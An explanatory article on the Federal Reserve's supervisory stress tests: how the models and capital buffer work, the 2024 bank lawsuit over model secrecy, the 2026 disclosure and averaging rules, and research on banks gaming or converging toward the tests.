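# Secret models, gaming and the 2024 bank lawsuit over Federal Reserve stress tests

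## How the Federal Reserve tests banks and why it kept its models secret

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs a supervisory stress test to estimate how much capital each of the country's large banks would lose in a severe recession. Since 2020 the results have set part of each bank's capital requirement. Capital is the money shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks tend to want less of it than regulators do, because they cannot pay out capital they must keep to shareholders as dividends or share buybacks.

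The calculation uses supervisory models, the Fed's equations for turning a hypothetical recession and a bank's data into projected losses, revenue and capital. For years the Fed published the recession and the results but only partial descriptions of the equations. It feared gaming, which means improving a test result without improving the quality the test is meant to measure. Banks disliked having a capital requirement they could not reproduce. Their trade groups sued in December 2024. On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6-1 to seek public comment on scenarios and models every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

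### The test, step by step

The Fed begins with a scenario, which is a hypothetical path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables. It sets the path of unemployment first and then chooses matching paths for other measures of economic activity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 vote. In normal times, unemployment in the scenario peaks at 10 percent or higher. Fed governor Michael Barr (2025) explained in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that a harsh scenario counteracts the tendency of borrowers to look safer than they are when the economy is doing well. Banks with large trading operations also face a "global market shock", a sudden market upheaval that hits their trading positions in the first quarter of the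 scenario. For certain large and interconnected banks, the Fed also assumes the default of the trading partner to which each bank has the largest exposure.

The test also uses detailed data that banks report to the Fed on their loans, securities and other positions. Ben Bernanke said in *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), a speech he gave as Fed chair, that the data covered more than 350 million retail loans, including credit cards and mortgages. The Fed applies the recession scenario to a bank's balance sheet on a single day, the jump-off date, which was December 31 under the rules in force before the recent changes.

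The Federal Reserve feeds these inputs into 21 component models, which it sorts into four groups. Credit risk models project losses on loans, and market risk models project losses on trading positions, securities and other assets that banks carry at fair value. Net revenue models cover income and expenses. Aggregation models combine these results to calculate income before tax and then capital.

A loan model typically multiplies the chance that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt the bank would then lose and the amount outstanding at that point. For an invented mortgage of $200,000 with a 5 percent chance of default and a 30 percent loss if default occurs, the projected loss is 0.05 × 0.30 × $200,000, or $3,000. The stress scenario changes the chance of default and the share lost. The Fed uses regressions on historical data to estimate, for example, how much each extra percentage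 point of unemployment raises the default rate. This multiplier is called a coefficient. Coefficients matter in the later dispute because a bank that has them can calculate in advance how much capital a given loan will require, instead of guessing from the list of variables in the equation.

The Fed projects a bank's capital for each of nine quarters by starting with revenue, subtracting expenses and losses, and adjusting for taxes and other items. It assumes that the balance sheet stays the same throughout, so a bank cannot "shrink to health" on paper by planning to stop lending just when households and firms need credit. The key measure is the CET1 ratio, which is common equity tier 1 capital (the kind that absorbs losses first) divided by risk-weighted assets, which count riskier assets more heavily.

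From the path of that ratio the Fed calculates the stress capital buffer, the capital that a bank must hold above its minimum:

**stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, with a floor of 2.5%**

Suppose a bank's capital ratio starts at 12.0 percent and falls to a low of 9.0 percent in the sixth quarter, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 12.0 − 9.0 + 0.5 = 3.5 percent. If the ratio had fallen only to 10.5 percent, the formula would have given 2.0 percent, so the floor of 2.5 percent would have applied instead. Because the formula uses the decline in the ratio, raising more capital before the test does little to reduce the buffer, since it lifts both the starting point and the low point. The bank has to reduce the projected decline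 instead.

If the same bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, its 3.5 percent buffer is $35 billion. A change in its holdings that lifts the low point from 9.0 to 9.5 percent frees $5 billion. The test has worked if the bank's actual losses in a recession would shrink to match. Otherwise the change is gaming, but the Fed publishes the same number in both cases.

### From crisis measure to capital rule

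The first test, in the spring of 2009, was instead meant to inform investors, who did not know how large the banks' mortgage losses were and, in Barr's account, assumed the worst. The Fed and other regulators examined 19 large institutions, published estimated losses bank by bank, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten raised their share from private sources within six months. The Fed did not yet have much of a secret model to protect. Bernanke recalled that supervisors, under great time pressure, started with the banks' own loss estimates and adjusted them.

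Congress required regular stress tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and over the following years the Fed built its own models so that it no longer had to rely on the banks' figures. From 2011 it used the tests in a broader yearly review of each bank's capital plan. If a bank missed the numerical requirements, or if supervisors thought its planning was poor, the board could object and restrict payments to shareholders. The tests could therefore affect these payments well before 2020, but they did so as part of supervision, in which officials judged each bank's plan individually and could allow for its peculiarities.

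Banks complained that this process was separate from the ordinary capital rules and hard to predict. The Fed responded in March 2020 with the stress capital buffer, which combined the stress test results with the rest of the capital requirements (Federal Reserve, 2020). According to *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Fed’s Final “Stress Capital Buffer”* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the change ended the quantitative pass/fail verdict and, from October 1, 2020, required a bank to meet its buffer every day to avoid limits on its payouts. Under the old review, a bank's capital could fall, within bounds, between tests.

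That reform also made secrecy much harder to defend legally. US agencies generally adopt binding rules through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule and answers public comments before adopting it. The Fed did this for the buffer formula, which it proposed in April 2018. But the formula's most important input comes from the models and the scenario, and the Fed had not put those through the same procedure. A bank could read the whole published rule and still not know why its requirement was 3.5 percent rather than 2.9 percent, so it could easily argue that the models were themselves part of the rule.

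Barr opposes publishing the models for comment. In 2025 he proposed that the Fed stop using test results to set the buffer and set it by ordinary regulation instead. He argued that this would remove the legal justification for publishing models and scenarios for comment, but acknowledged that requirements would then be less closely fitted to each bank's risks.

### What banks could see before 2025

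"Secret" needs some qualification, since the Fed disclosed a lot and kept adding to it.

Banks received the finished scenario by February 15 each year. They had no say in it, but they did see it before the Fed ran the test. It arrived about six weeks after the jump-off date of December 31, too late for banks to change the balance sheet being tested. This guarded against window dressing, in which a bank temporarily changes its balance sheet around the date of measurement, for instance by selling risky bonds on December 30 and buying them back in January. Banks knew the date in advance but not exactly which risks would lead to large losses in that year's scenario, although the Fed had published its general approach to scenario design in 2013 and added a formula for house prices in 2019.

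The Fed at first published general descriptions of its models in an appendix to each year's results. In February 2019 it announced that it would also publish "certain equations" and the key variables behind each model's results (Federal Reserve, 2019). The disclosures it released that March also included ranges of projected loss rates for loans grouped by risk characteristics, and portfolios of hypothetical loans with the loss rates the Fed's models projected for them (Federal Reserve, 2019). Outsiders could run the same hypothetical loans through a different model and compare the results. The loss-rate detail initially covered only corporate loans and credit cards, though the models for those two categories had accounted for roughly half of projected loan losses in the 2018 test.

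Under the Federal Reserve's *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019), the Fed would generally tell a bank nothing about the test that it did not also tell the public, so a bank could not get a private explanation of a surprising result. The Fed would also phase in a model change over two years if it moved any bank's CET1 ratio by at least half a percentage point, averaging the old and new versions in the first year.

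The Fed did not release the complete set of equations with their coefficients until its 2025 proposal, which also gave fuller accounts of each model's assumptions and limitations and of the alternatives it had considered. Barr thinks the earlier disclosures were ample and that banks were "far from uninformed", but the Fed argued in the proposal that more detail would help banks assess accurately how a change in their business would alter their requirements. Both can be right. A bank deciding whether to buy a portfolio of car loans has an honest reason to want that calculation, but a bank would also need it to game the test.

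### Why the Fed withheld the rest

Bernanke gave an early public defense of the secrecy in April 2013. He said bankers were calling the models a "black box", and he agreed that they should understand in general terms how the models worked. But the Fed had chosen not to publish the full specifications. He worried that banks would otherwise stop maintaining their own risk models and adopt the Fed's, since that would make the test easier to pass. The result could be what he called a "model monoculture", in which all banks rely on the same model and so share its blind spots. He also thought supervisors could learn from cases where a bank's model and the Fed's produced different results for the same portfolio.

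Stanley Fischer, later the Fed's vice chair, emphasized gaming more. He said the Fed did not release "the full details that banks could use to manage to the test", Fox Business reported in *Fischer*.

The Fed made the argument at greater length in a notice in the Federal Register (2019), published the same day as the policy statement. It wrote that banks with access to the full models could adjust their businesses to change their results "without actually changing the risks they face". This is possible only where a model is wrong, because if it measured every risk correctly, a bank could lower its projected loss only by lowering its real one. For example, two kinds of loan might each lose 5 percent in a recession, while the model projects 5 percent for one and 3 percent for the other. A bank that knows this can move its money into the second kind and hold less capital against the same risk.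 Every model of a rare event has such errors, and publishing the models would help banks find them.

The notice also described a risk to the whole banking system. Because all large banks face the same models, they would all find the same assets whose risk the models understate, and might crowd into them. A shock to that asset class would then hit every large bank at once. The notice separately cited the danger of a model monoculture, but crowding could happen even if banks kept excellent models of their own, because the Fed's model would make the same assets cheap for all of them to hold.

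The Fed's 2019 case for secrecy was mostly a forecast. It wrote in its notice that banks "could conceivably" behave this way. One outside commenter did offer a precedent, the stress test that a federal regulator had once applied to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The commenter believed full disclosure had made that test useless. The Fed also conceded that publishing its models would let academics find mistakes in them, make the results more credible, and help banks plan. It described its partial disclosures as a balance between these benefits and the risks.

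The monoculture argument seems the weaker part of the case for secrecy. The Fed already runs one set of models over every bank because it wants two banks with the same portfolio to get the same result. Any blind spot in those models therefore affects every bank's requirement, whether or not the models are public. Secrecy has the narrower effect of preserving banks' incentive to assess their risks independently. The largest banks have to run their own stress tests anyway, though they might not put much effort into a model whose results differed from the Fed's.

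The gaming argument is harder to dismiss, partly because the models change slowly. Barr has likened full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". That comparison fits the scenario better than the models, which are closer to a marking scheme. Each scenario is used for only one year, and under the old calendar banks received it too late to rearrange the balance sheet it applied to. The models, however, stay in use from one test to the next, and the Fed aims to keep them stable. A bank that learned their weak points could build a lasting business around them, without having to make its balance sheet look safer every December.

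## The lawsuit and the rules that opened the models to the public

On December 24, 2024, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other trade groups sued the Fed's board in federal court in Ohio. The institute represents large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The other groups were the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Bankers League. They all wanted the Fed to put its models and scenarios through public notice and comment. They wrote in their complaint that they did not oppose stress tests or a capital buffer based on the results.

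### What the banks argued

The groups mainly argued that the models and the scenario are rules with the force of law, so the Fed could not adopt or change them without asking for comment. The models and the scenario determine the size of a bank's buffer, and a bank that misses its buffer automatically faces limits on its payouts and on bonuses.

The groups also accused the Fed of holding banks to secret law. A federal statute requires agencies to publish generally applicable rules, and constitutional due process requires fair notice before the government restricts what owners do with their assets. This argument was stronger against the models than against the scenario, which the Fed published every year.

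The groups also challenged the 2019 and 2020 decisions that had set up the system. In January 2018, The Clearing House, a predecessor of the Bank Policy Institute, had asked the Fed to disclose its models and scenarios in full and to take public comment on both, but the Fed declined. When banks asked again during the 2020 rulemaking, the Fed replied that its stress test methodology "was not part of the proposal". That was a weak answer, because the 2020 rule turned the output of that methodology into a capital requirement.

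The groups replied that supervisors could catch gaming through monitoring. They added that if a bank could improve its result without reducing its risk, the model was at fault, and outside experts could help fix it once they could see it. They were right that flaws in the model create the opportunity for gaming, but their remedy depends on somebody reporting those flaws. A bank that discovers that the model understates losses on an asset it owns benefits from keeping quiet. Academics don't have that motive, but they lack the confidential loan data that banks send to the Fed.

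As evidence of harm, the groups pointed to requirements that moved by billions of dollars from year to year "with no evident reason". They compared the Fed's 2018 scenario, in which the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds stayed unchanged through the recession, with its 2019 scenario, in which the yield fell by about 2.2 percentage points. Existing bonds gain value when yields fall, so a bank with many long-term bonds would have done much better under the 2019 scenario with the same holdings. However, banks could read both scenarios, so the comparison is better evidence of the Fed's wide discretion than of the effect of secret models.

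They had a stronger example in operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, cyberattacks, legal violations and similar failures. These losses made up 22 percent of all projected losses in the 2024 test and about 25 percent in 2023, but the Fed published only the total for all banks. A bank could not find out how much operational risk had added to its own buffer, so it had little basis for disputing the figure.

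Banks had been able to appeal their results to the Fed since 2020, though the groups wrote that appeals rarely succeeded. Goldman Sachs won one in August 2024, four months before the lawsuit, when the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 6.4 to 6.2 percent after accepting that some of its past expenses were unlikely to recur. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a cut of that size would lower required capital by $2 billion. Both sides could cite the case. The Fed had corrected a mistake without publishing its models, but Goldman could spot it only because it concerned the bank's own expenses. An error in a coefficient estimated from the whole industry's data would have been much harder to find from outside.

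The groups asked the court to declare the models and scenarios for 2024, 2025 and 2026 unlawful and to require notice and comment before the 2026 test began. They also asked it to set aside the 2019 and 2020 decisions, including the rule that created the stress capital buffer. The second request is hard to reconcile with their assurance that they did not want to upend capital requirements. Their practical aim was narrower, and the Fed had already promised much of it by the time they filed.

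### The Fed changes course before a ruling

The day before, the Fed had announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework of administrative* (2024) that it would seek comment on "significant changes" to the test, citing an "evolving legal landscape." Six months earlier, the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. That decision was one of several that made courts less friendly to regulators, though it did not concern notice and comment. The Fed presented its plan as a way to make the test more resilient to legal changes and did not concede that the test was unlawful.

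The groups welcomed the announcement in their complaint but sued anyway, because the deadline for challenging some of the 2019 decisions fell in February 2025 and they did not want to depend on a promise. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, later regretted in a statement that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes the statement.

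On March 21, 2025, the groups asked for judgment without a trial, and on May 27 the court paused the case while the Fed wrote new rules, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case timeline. Both sides had requested the pause, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) noted. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026) that the groups decided in early December 2026 to withdraw the suit because the Fed had met their main demands. The court had not decided whether a stress test model is a rule, so a later board that wanted to restore secrecy could expect the same lawsuit.

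The Fed's first formal proposal, in April 2025, dealt with volatility. It would base each buffer on the average of two years' results and start new buffers on January 1 instead of October 1, giving banks more time to adjust. Banks that the Fed tests only every other year would keep a buffer based on a single result unless they volunteered for the extra test, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Barr, who had stepped down as vice chair for supervision that February but remained a governor, cast the only vote against the proposal.

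The Fed took the larger step on October 24, 2025, when it published the models for comment, along with a revised framework for designing scenarios and the proposed scenarios for 2026. The vote was again 6-1. The final rules were still almost a year away, but publishing the models had in effect ended the secrecy, because the Fed could not take the information back.

That left the 2026 test between the old system and the new one. On February 4, 2026, the Fed adopted final scenarios "substantially similar" to those it had proposed and voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Bowman wanted to wait for public feedback on the models before using them to calculate new requirements. Barr dissented, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that notice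 and comment "would cause the tests to stagnate" and that the freeze was an early example, because banks would hold capital against outdated estimates of their risks.

The Fed still ran the test, and all 32 banks passed in June, according to *All 32 of the nation's biggest banks clear the Fed's annual* (ABC News, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that their combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform. The freeze therefore probably left many banks with higher requirements than a new calculation would have. But Barr objected to the delay, and in another year the same delay could keep requirements too low.

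### What the final rules changed

The board adopted two final rules on September 30, 2026. The first, on disclosure and comment, requires the Fed to invite comment on the scenarios each year and on any material change to a model before using it. Unchanged models do not need another round of comment. The second rule introduces averaging. Both stayed close to the 2025 proposals, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Twelve days before the vote, Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that Bowman had pointed to two new provisions prompted by public comments.

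The new method averages the results of two consecutive annual tests. Suppose one year's test projects that a bank's CET1 ratio will fall by 3.0 percentage points, and the next year's projects a fall of 5.0. Leaving dividends aside, the old method would raise the buffer from 3.0 to 5.0 percent, while the new one sets it at (3.0 + 5.0) ÷ 2 = 4.0 percent. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $40 billion instead of $50 billion. If the projected decline returns to 3.0 points in the third year, the old method would lower the buffer to 3.0 percent, while the new one would average 5.0 and 3.0 and keep it at 4.0 for another year.

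The Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50 percent. That is plausible, because under averaging the buffer changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out of the calculation. If results vary randomly around a stable level, the typical yearly change is half what it would be without averaging. However, averaging also makes requirements respond more slowly when a bank becomes riskier.

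Averaging begins in 2028 so that the calculation uses only models that have gone through public comment. The first average should therefore combine results from the 2027 and 2028 tests.

With the final rules, the Fed also opened a 60-day comment period on its model of noninterest income, which includes card, investment banking and wealth management fees. It wants the model to better reflect differences between banks' businesses. The trade groups have already suggested improvements, including better modeling of how this income moves with related expenses. When merger fees fall in a recession, for instance, banks usually pay smaller bonuses too, so a model that projected the lost fees but not the lower bonuses would overstate the drop in profits. Supporters of disclosure hope for this kind of correction, which would also tend to reduce the capital that banks with large fee businesses must hold.

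### How the calendar limits gaming

To take public comment on its scenarios and still finish on time, the Fed has to publish a draft in the autumn. With the old jump-off date of December 31, banks would have had weeks to window-dress their balance sheets for a scenario they could already read.

The Federal Reserve therefore proposed in October 2025 to move the jump-off date to September 30, before it publishes the draft scenario. The balance sheet that the scenario applies to would then be fixed before banks could study the draft. The change would not stop a bank from lobbying in its comments for a milder scenario, and the bank would know which version would suit its holdings.

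The 2026 test did not have this protection. The Fed published the draft scenarios on October 24, 2025, while the jump-off date was still December 31, so banks had more than two months to rearrange their holdings. They did not yet know that the Fed would freeze the buffers. The Fed had also changed several of its models for that test, so the unusually small decline in capital in June 2026 does not show that banks rearranged their holdings.

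Trading positions need separate treatment because a bank can change them within days. The Fed measures them on a date it picks from a window, which it proposed to widen. A bank can keep its trading book artificially safe for one known day at little cost, but doing so for months means giving up the profits from the trades. Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations will also face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A bank positioned to gain from falling interest rates, for example, might do well in one shock and badly in the other.

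Averaging spreads the benefit of window dressing over two years but does not reduce the total. If a bank uses window dressing to cut one year's projected decline by a full percentage point, its buffer falls by half a point that year and half a point the next.

With the new calendar, the Fed has also accepted older data in exchange for giving banks fewer chances to window-dress their balance sheets. Under the previous schedule, a buffer took effect on October 1, nine months after the date of the balance sheet it was based on. The new schedule has a jump-off date of September 30 and starts buffers on the January 1 after the test, so the gap is fifteen months, and half of the averaged result comes from data a year older still.

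All of these measures protect the scenario or the date, and none of them protects the models.

### The benefits the Fed expects and Barr's objections

The Fed expects disclosure to make it more accountable and to bring two benefits it had already acknowledged in 2019, outside corrections and better planning. Hintze (2026) reported that Bowman also expects better market discipline, meaning that investors who understand a bank's test result can judge its risks and price its shares and debt accordingly. Better planning is the most straightforward benefit because it follows directly from knowing the coefficients. Outside corrections and market discipline depend on someone having the skill and motive to study the models and test results.

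Barr accepts that the Fed should explain its test but thinks publishing everything will weaken it. In an October 2025 dissent, Barr (2025) warned of an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort" about the strength of the banking system. Any material improvement to a model must now go through a public process, so he expects the models to fall behind as banks and markets change.

The first round partly supports him. The Fed published the models in October 2025 and finished the rules eleven months later, with a freeze on buffers in between. But it had to open every model at once while designing the process, and later changes should be smaller. Urgent changes would be harder. If the Fed discovered in March that banks were crowding into an asset that one of its models treats too leniently, it might have to run that year's test with the model anyway, knowing that banks were exploiting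 it. An agency can skip notice and comment when it has good cause, but courts read that exception narrowly, as the Bank Policy Institute and its allies pointed out in their complaint.

Barr also expects most comments to argue that the projected losses are too high. Banks will study the models closely and object to losses that look too high, but they have no reason to object to losses that look too low. Few others have enough money at stake to hire analysts who could make the opposite case. Even if every comment is accurate, the Fed will hear about overestimates far more often than underestimates, and required capital will gradually fall as the Fed corrects the errors reported to it.

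In their complaint, the banks praised the notice and comment process for a separate set of capital rules that US regulators had proposed in 2023. After heavy criticism from businesses, civil rights advocates, academics and others, the Fed's chair and Barr, its vice chair for supervision, promised substantial changes. The banks thought the process had improved a flawed rule, but Barr had seen firsthand how hard it is to raise capital requirements once the affected companies can contest each assumption.

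Barr suspected that the decline he forecast had already begun. The model changes that the Fed proposed in October 2025 would have raised banks' projected capital under stress by about $115 billion, before an offset that he doubted. When the test projects a smaller loss of capital, banks need a smaller buffer. The Fed maintained that its changes were not designed to alter overall requirements materially, and it repeated in September 2026 that it expected no material effect. Those statements concern the rules as adopted and assume that banks go on behaving as they do now, while Barr's forecast concerned what happens after banks learn to use the models and the comment process. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2026) added that the stress test changes, combined with other proposals then before the board, would lower capital.

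His concern about irreversibility is hard to answer. A future board could repeal the rules, but banks would still have the equations. The board would have to replace the models with substantially different ones to restore secrecy, and defend that choice in court.

Under Barr's alternative, the Fed would set the buffer by ordinary regulation and be free to use the stress test to look for weaknesses in banks. Because no bank's legal requirement would depend on the result, the Fed could change its models whenever it learned something, try unusual scenarios and keep the details confidential. After the final vote, Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, similarly called for a flexible test that supervisors could use to challenge banks' assumptions and press them to fix problems.

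A version of this system already applies to US banks outside the stress capital buffer, which have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, whatever they hold. A single number would be much cruder for the largest banks. Goldman's buffer after its appeal was 6.2 percent, while the safest banks are at the 2.5 percent floor. A uniform buffer between the two would be too low for Goldman or too high for the safest banks. A bank could also game this simpler, public formula by taking on risks that the ordinary capital rules miss, because its buffer would not rise.

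Neither the banks nor most of the board wanted that trade. The trade groups had supported using test results to set the buffer in their complaint, and Barr was the only governor to vote against the final rules.

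## What theory and bank behaviour show about disclosure and gaming

Suppose a bank has $50 billion in each of two types of loan, and both types would lose 6 percent in a severe recession, for a total loss of $6 billion. The Fed's model projects the right loss for the second type but only 4 percent for the first, so it projects a total loss of $5 billion ($2 billion on the first type and $3 billion on the second). If the bank moves everything into the first type, the projected loss drops to $4 billion while the true loss stays at $6 billion. The model's understatement of the loss grows from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the bank can hold about $1 billion less capital against the same risk.

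To do this, the bank has to know which type the model treats leniently, and secrecy makes that harder to find out. But secrecy can also discourage sound lending. Suppose the bank could lend $10 billion to a group of borrowers it knows well, and its own records suggest that the loans would lose 4 percent ($400 million) in a recession. The Fed's model might also project 4 percent, or it might project 9 percent ($900 million) because it doesn't distinguish these borrowers from riskier ones. The bank would learn which only after making the loans, so it might decide not to make them.

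### When secrecy works in theory

Leitner and Williams (2023) analyzed this trade-off mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. They consider a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its stress test model. The bank wants the risky asset whatever its value, because it doesn't bear all the harm its failure would cause. The regulator wants the bank to hold the risky asset only if its value is high enough.

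The safe asset always passes the test. The risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark, which the bank knows in advance. If the risky asset fails, the bank has to switch to the safe one and bears some cost, such as a fall in its share price. The regulator must decide whether to reveal its estimate before the bank chooses an asset.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows for certain whether it will pass, so what it knows about the risky asset no longer affects its choice. It buys the asset whenever the estimate is above the pass mark, even if it knows the estimate is much too high. This is the same gaming as in the example of the two loan types.

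If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to take a chance. It buys the risky asset only if

**chance of passing × gain from passing − chance of failing × cost of failing ≥ 0**

The regulator's estimate tends to be higher for better assets, so a bank with a good asset is more confident of passing. Secrecy therefore makes the bank use what it knows about the asset. For example, if a bank that invests gains 1 when it passes and loses 3 when it fails, it invests only if its chance of passing is at least 75 percent. The table uses these values for three invented loans.

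| Loan | Chance of passing | Expected payoff | Chance of passing an easier test | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 40% | −1.4 | 55% | −0.8 |
| Sound but unusual | 70% | −0.2 | 80% | +0.2 |
| Plainly sound | 90% | +0.6 | 95% | +0.8 |

With the original pass mark, secrecy deters the bank from making the bad loan, which it would have made 40 percent of the time under full disclosure. It also deters the bank from making the sound but unusual loan. The regulator can fix this by lowering the pass mark, so that the bank makes both sound loans and still avoids the bad one.

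Leitner and Williams prove more generally that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, secrecy with a well-chosen mark always beats full disclosure. The outcome is less simple than in the table, because even with the best pass mark, the bank makes some investments the regulator would rather it avoided. The regulator also has to fail some assets that it would prefer to pass once the bank has bought them, because the threat of failure keeps the bank careful.

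The regulator can sometimes do even better by revealing a little information. It could announce only whether its estimate is above a cutoff set higher than the pass mark. A bank told that the estimate is above the cutoff knows it will pass and games the test, while a bank told that it is below learns that failure is more likely than it had thought and becomes more cautious. In practice, a regulator might publicly approve the assets its model rates very highly and say nothing about the rest.

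Partial disclosure can be worthwhile when banks have a strong appetite for risk or lose little by failing. Under complete secrecy, the regulator would need a very high pass mark to restrain such banks, and would then reject many sound investments. With partial disclosure, it can lower the mark and rely on the announcement to restore some of the lost caution.

The result in favor of secrecy depends heavily on the regulator's freedom to adjust the pass mark. If the mark is fixed, or if the same one has to serve very different banks, full disclosure can be better. In Leitner and Williams's extreme case, half the banks lose nothing by failing, while failure is unacceptable to the other half. Secrecy doesn't restrain the first group, and it deters the second from making sound investments. The Fed is closer to this case than the main result assumes, because it runs the same models and scenario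 for banks with very different businesses and cannot set the difficulty separately for each.

The theory also covers only one test of one asset. In it, the bank can't learn from last year's results and outsiders can't correct the regulator's model, so it omits a large part of the case for disclosure. The evidence that secrecy deters sound lending is indirect. Leitner and Williams cite research by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino suggesting that banks cut mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would define a "qualified mortgage", a rule separate from the stress tests.

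In 2017 Daniel Tarullo, a departing Fed governor, suggested that if the Fed published its models, it would have to raise minimum capital requirements materially to counteract gaming. Leitner and Williams think this is only partly right. When banks lose little by failing the test, the best pass mark can be lower under disclosure than under secrecy, because secrecy needs a very high mark to have any effect. They also warn that banks could crowd into the hypothetical loan portfolios the Fed began publishing in 2019, whose results they could predict, and neglect sound loans whose results they couldn't.

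### Tested banks came to resemble one another

Banks may crowd into the same assets even if they know nothing about the models, because the Fed publishes each bank's result. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) models a regulator that can recognize banks that are safe in one kind of crisis. The regulator can't distinguish bad banks from "diversifying" ones, which would do well in a different kind of crisis. When it publishes its findings, investors may refuse to fund any bank it has not identified as safe. Banks foresee this and choose the portfolios the regulator can recognize as safe, so the banking system becomes less diversified. Dogra and Rhee concluded that a regulator should commit in advance to publishing results only when bad banks are either rare or very common.

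Bräuning and Fillat (2025), two Boston Fed economists, found in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* that stress tests had led the largest US banks to shift toward similarly diversified portfolios. The 2020 working paper that preceded the article, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending*, followed 19 tested banks from the third quarter of 2011 to the end of 2016. They ended the sample there because new capital standards were coming into force and could have confounded the results. Their data included nearly every corporate loan of at least $1 million that these banks held.

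The similarity measure compares the share of each bank's portfolio in each category. If one bank has 30 percent of its assets in consumer loans and another has 20 percent, they differ by 10 points in that category, and smaller differences across all categories mean greater similarity. Similarity among the tested banks rose by more than 5 percent on average after 2011, while it barely changed among large banks outside the tests.

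The differences between tested and untested banks could have causes other than the test, so Bräuning and Fillat also looked at banks after a bad result. Banks whose projected capital declines were in the worst quarter became more like the others over the following year. Their similarity to the better-scoring half grew about 6 percentage points more than other banks' did, and their similarity to the top tenth grew about 15 points more. This is consistent with banks responding to the test, although it comes from only 108 observations.

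Much of this adjustment may have been what the Fed wanted. Banks with poor results cut back most on the loans that contributed most to their projected losses. Bräuning and Fillat (2021), in *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending*, described this as a desirable policy outcome. If those loans really were riskier, the banks became safer and there was no gaming. The study measures what the banks held, and it would need the true losses in a severe recession to distinguish gaming from a real reduction in risk. The cutback also hurt borrowers. Investment growth at firms that borrowed only from banks with poor results fell by 14 percentage points more than at comparable firms that did not borrow from such banks.

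The effect on the whole system is more worrying. The typical bank's corporate loans became more diversified, but the combined loans of all the tested banks became more concentrated, because the banks were diversifying in the same way. Bräuning and Fillat caution that this does not prove the system became riskier, since banks may have been concentrating on safer borrowers. But the figures would be the same if the banks had all moved towards borrowers that only look safer in the Fed's model.

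The Fed had not yet published its full equations, so banks must have responded to what they could infer from their results and from partial disclosures. By 2016 a bank had only about five results of its own, so it would have struggled to work out the model alone. Banks reportedly hired consultants, some of them former Fed employees, to learn more about the model and about other banks' portfolios. The Fed had also disclosed that its corporate loan model used the borrower's industry and the bank's internal credit rating. Poorly scoring banks moved toward the top performers' mix of ratings and industries but showed no clear movement toward their mix of regions. This is only weak evidence that disclosure had an effect, because ratings and industries might matter most for losses anyway, and the tested banks as a group also became more alike by region over the whole period.

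The study therefore shows only that banks converged despite the secrecy, not how much more they would converge once they had the equations. The Fed may have given up less protection by publishing its models than defenders of secrecy feared, but banks that adjusted this much using rough guesses could adjust much further with exact figures.

Banks can also improve their results by keeping more capital. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested banks cut their dividends significantly more than untested banks did. The extra capital is a real improvement for as long as the bank keeps it, and the cut would be window dressing only if the bank made up for it soon after the test.

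### Lowering the result without lowering the risk

European banks have much more control over their results because they run the models themselves. They project their own losses using a scenario and a common method from the European Banking Authority. Supervisors check the projections against their own models and may ask for changes. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) studied how 50 banks' models changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests in *Modeling Your Stress Away*. The *Journal of Banking and Finance* published a later version in 2024.

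The banks did not publish their models, but the authority published detailed loss rates for each bank by country and type of loan. Niepmann and Stebunovs used these to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation. They could then run one year's models on the other year's scenario and loans:

| | 2014 models | 2016 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 scenario and loans | €254 billion | €387 billion |
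| 2016 scenario and loans | €237 billion | €179 billion |

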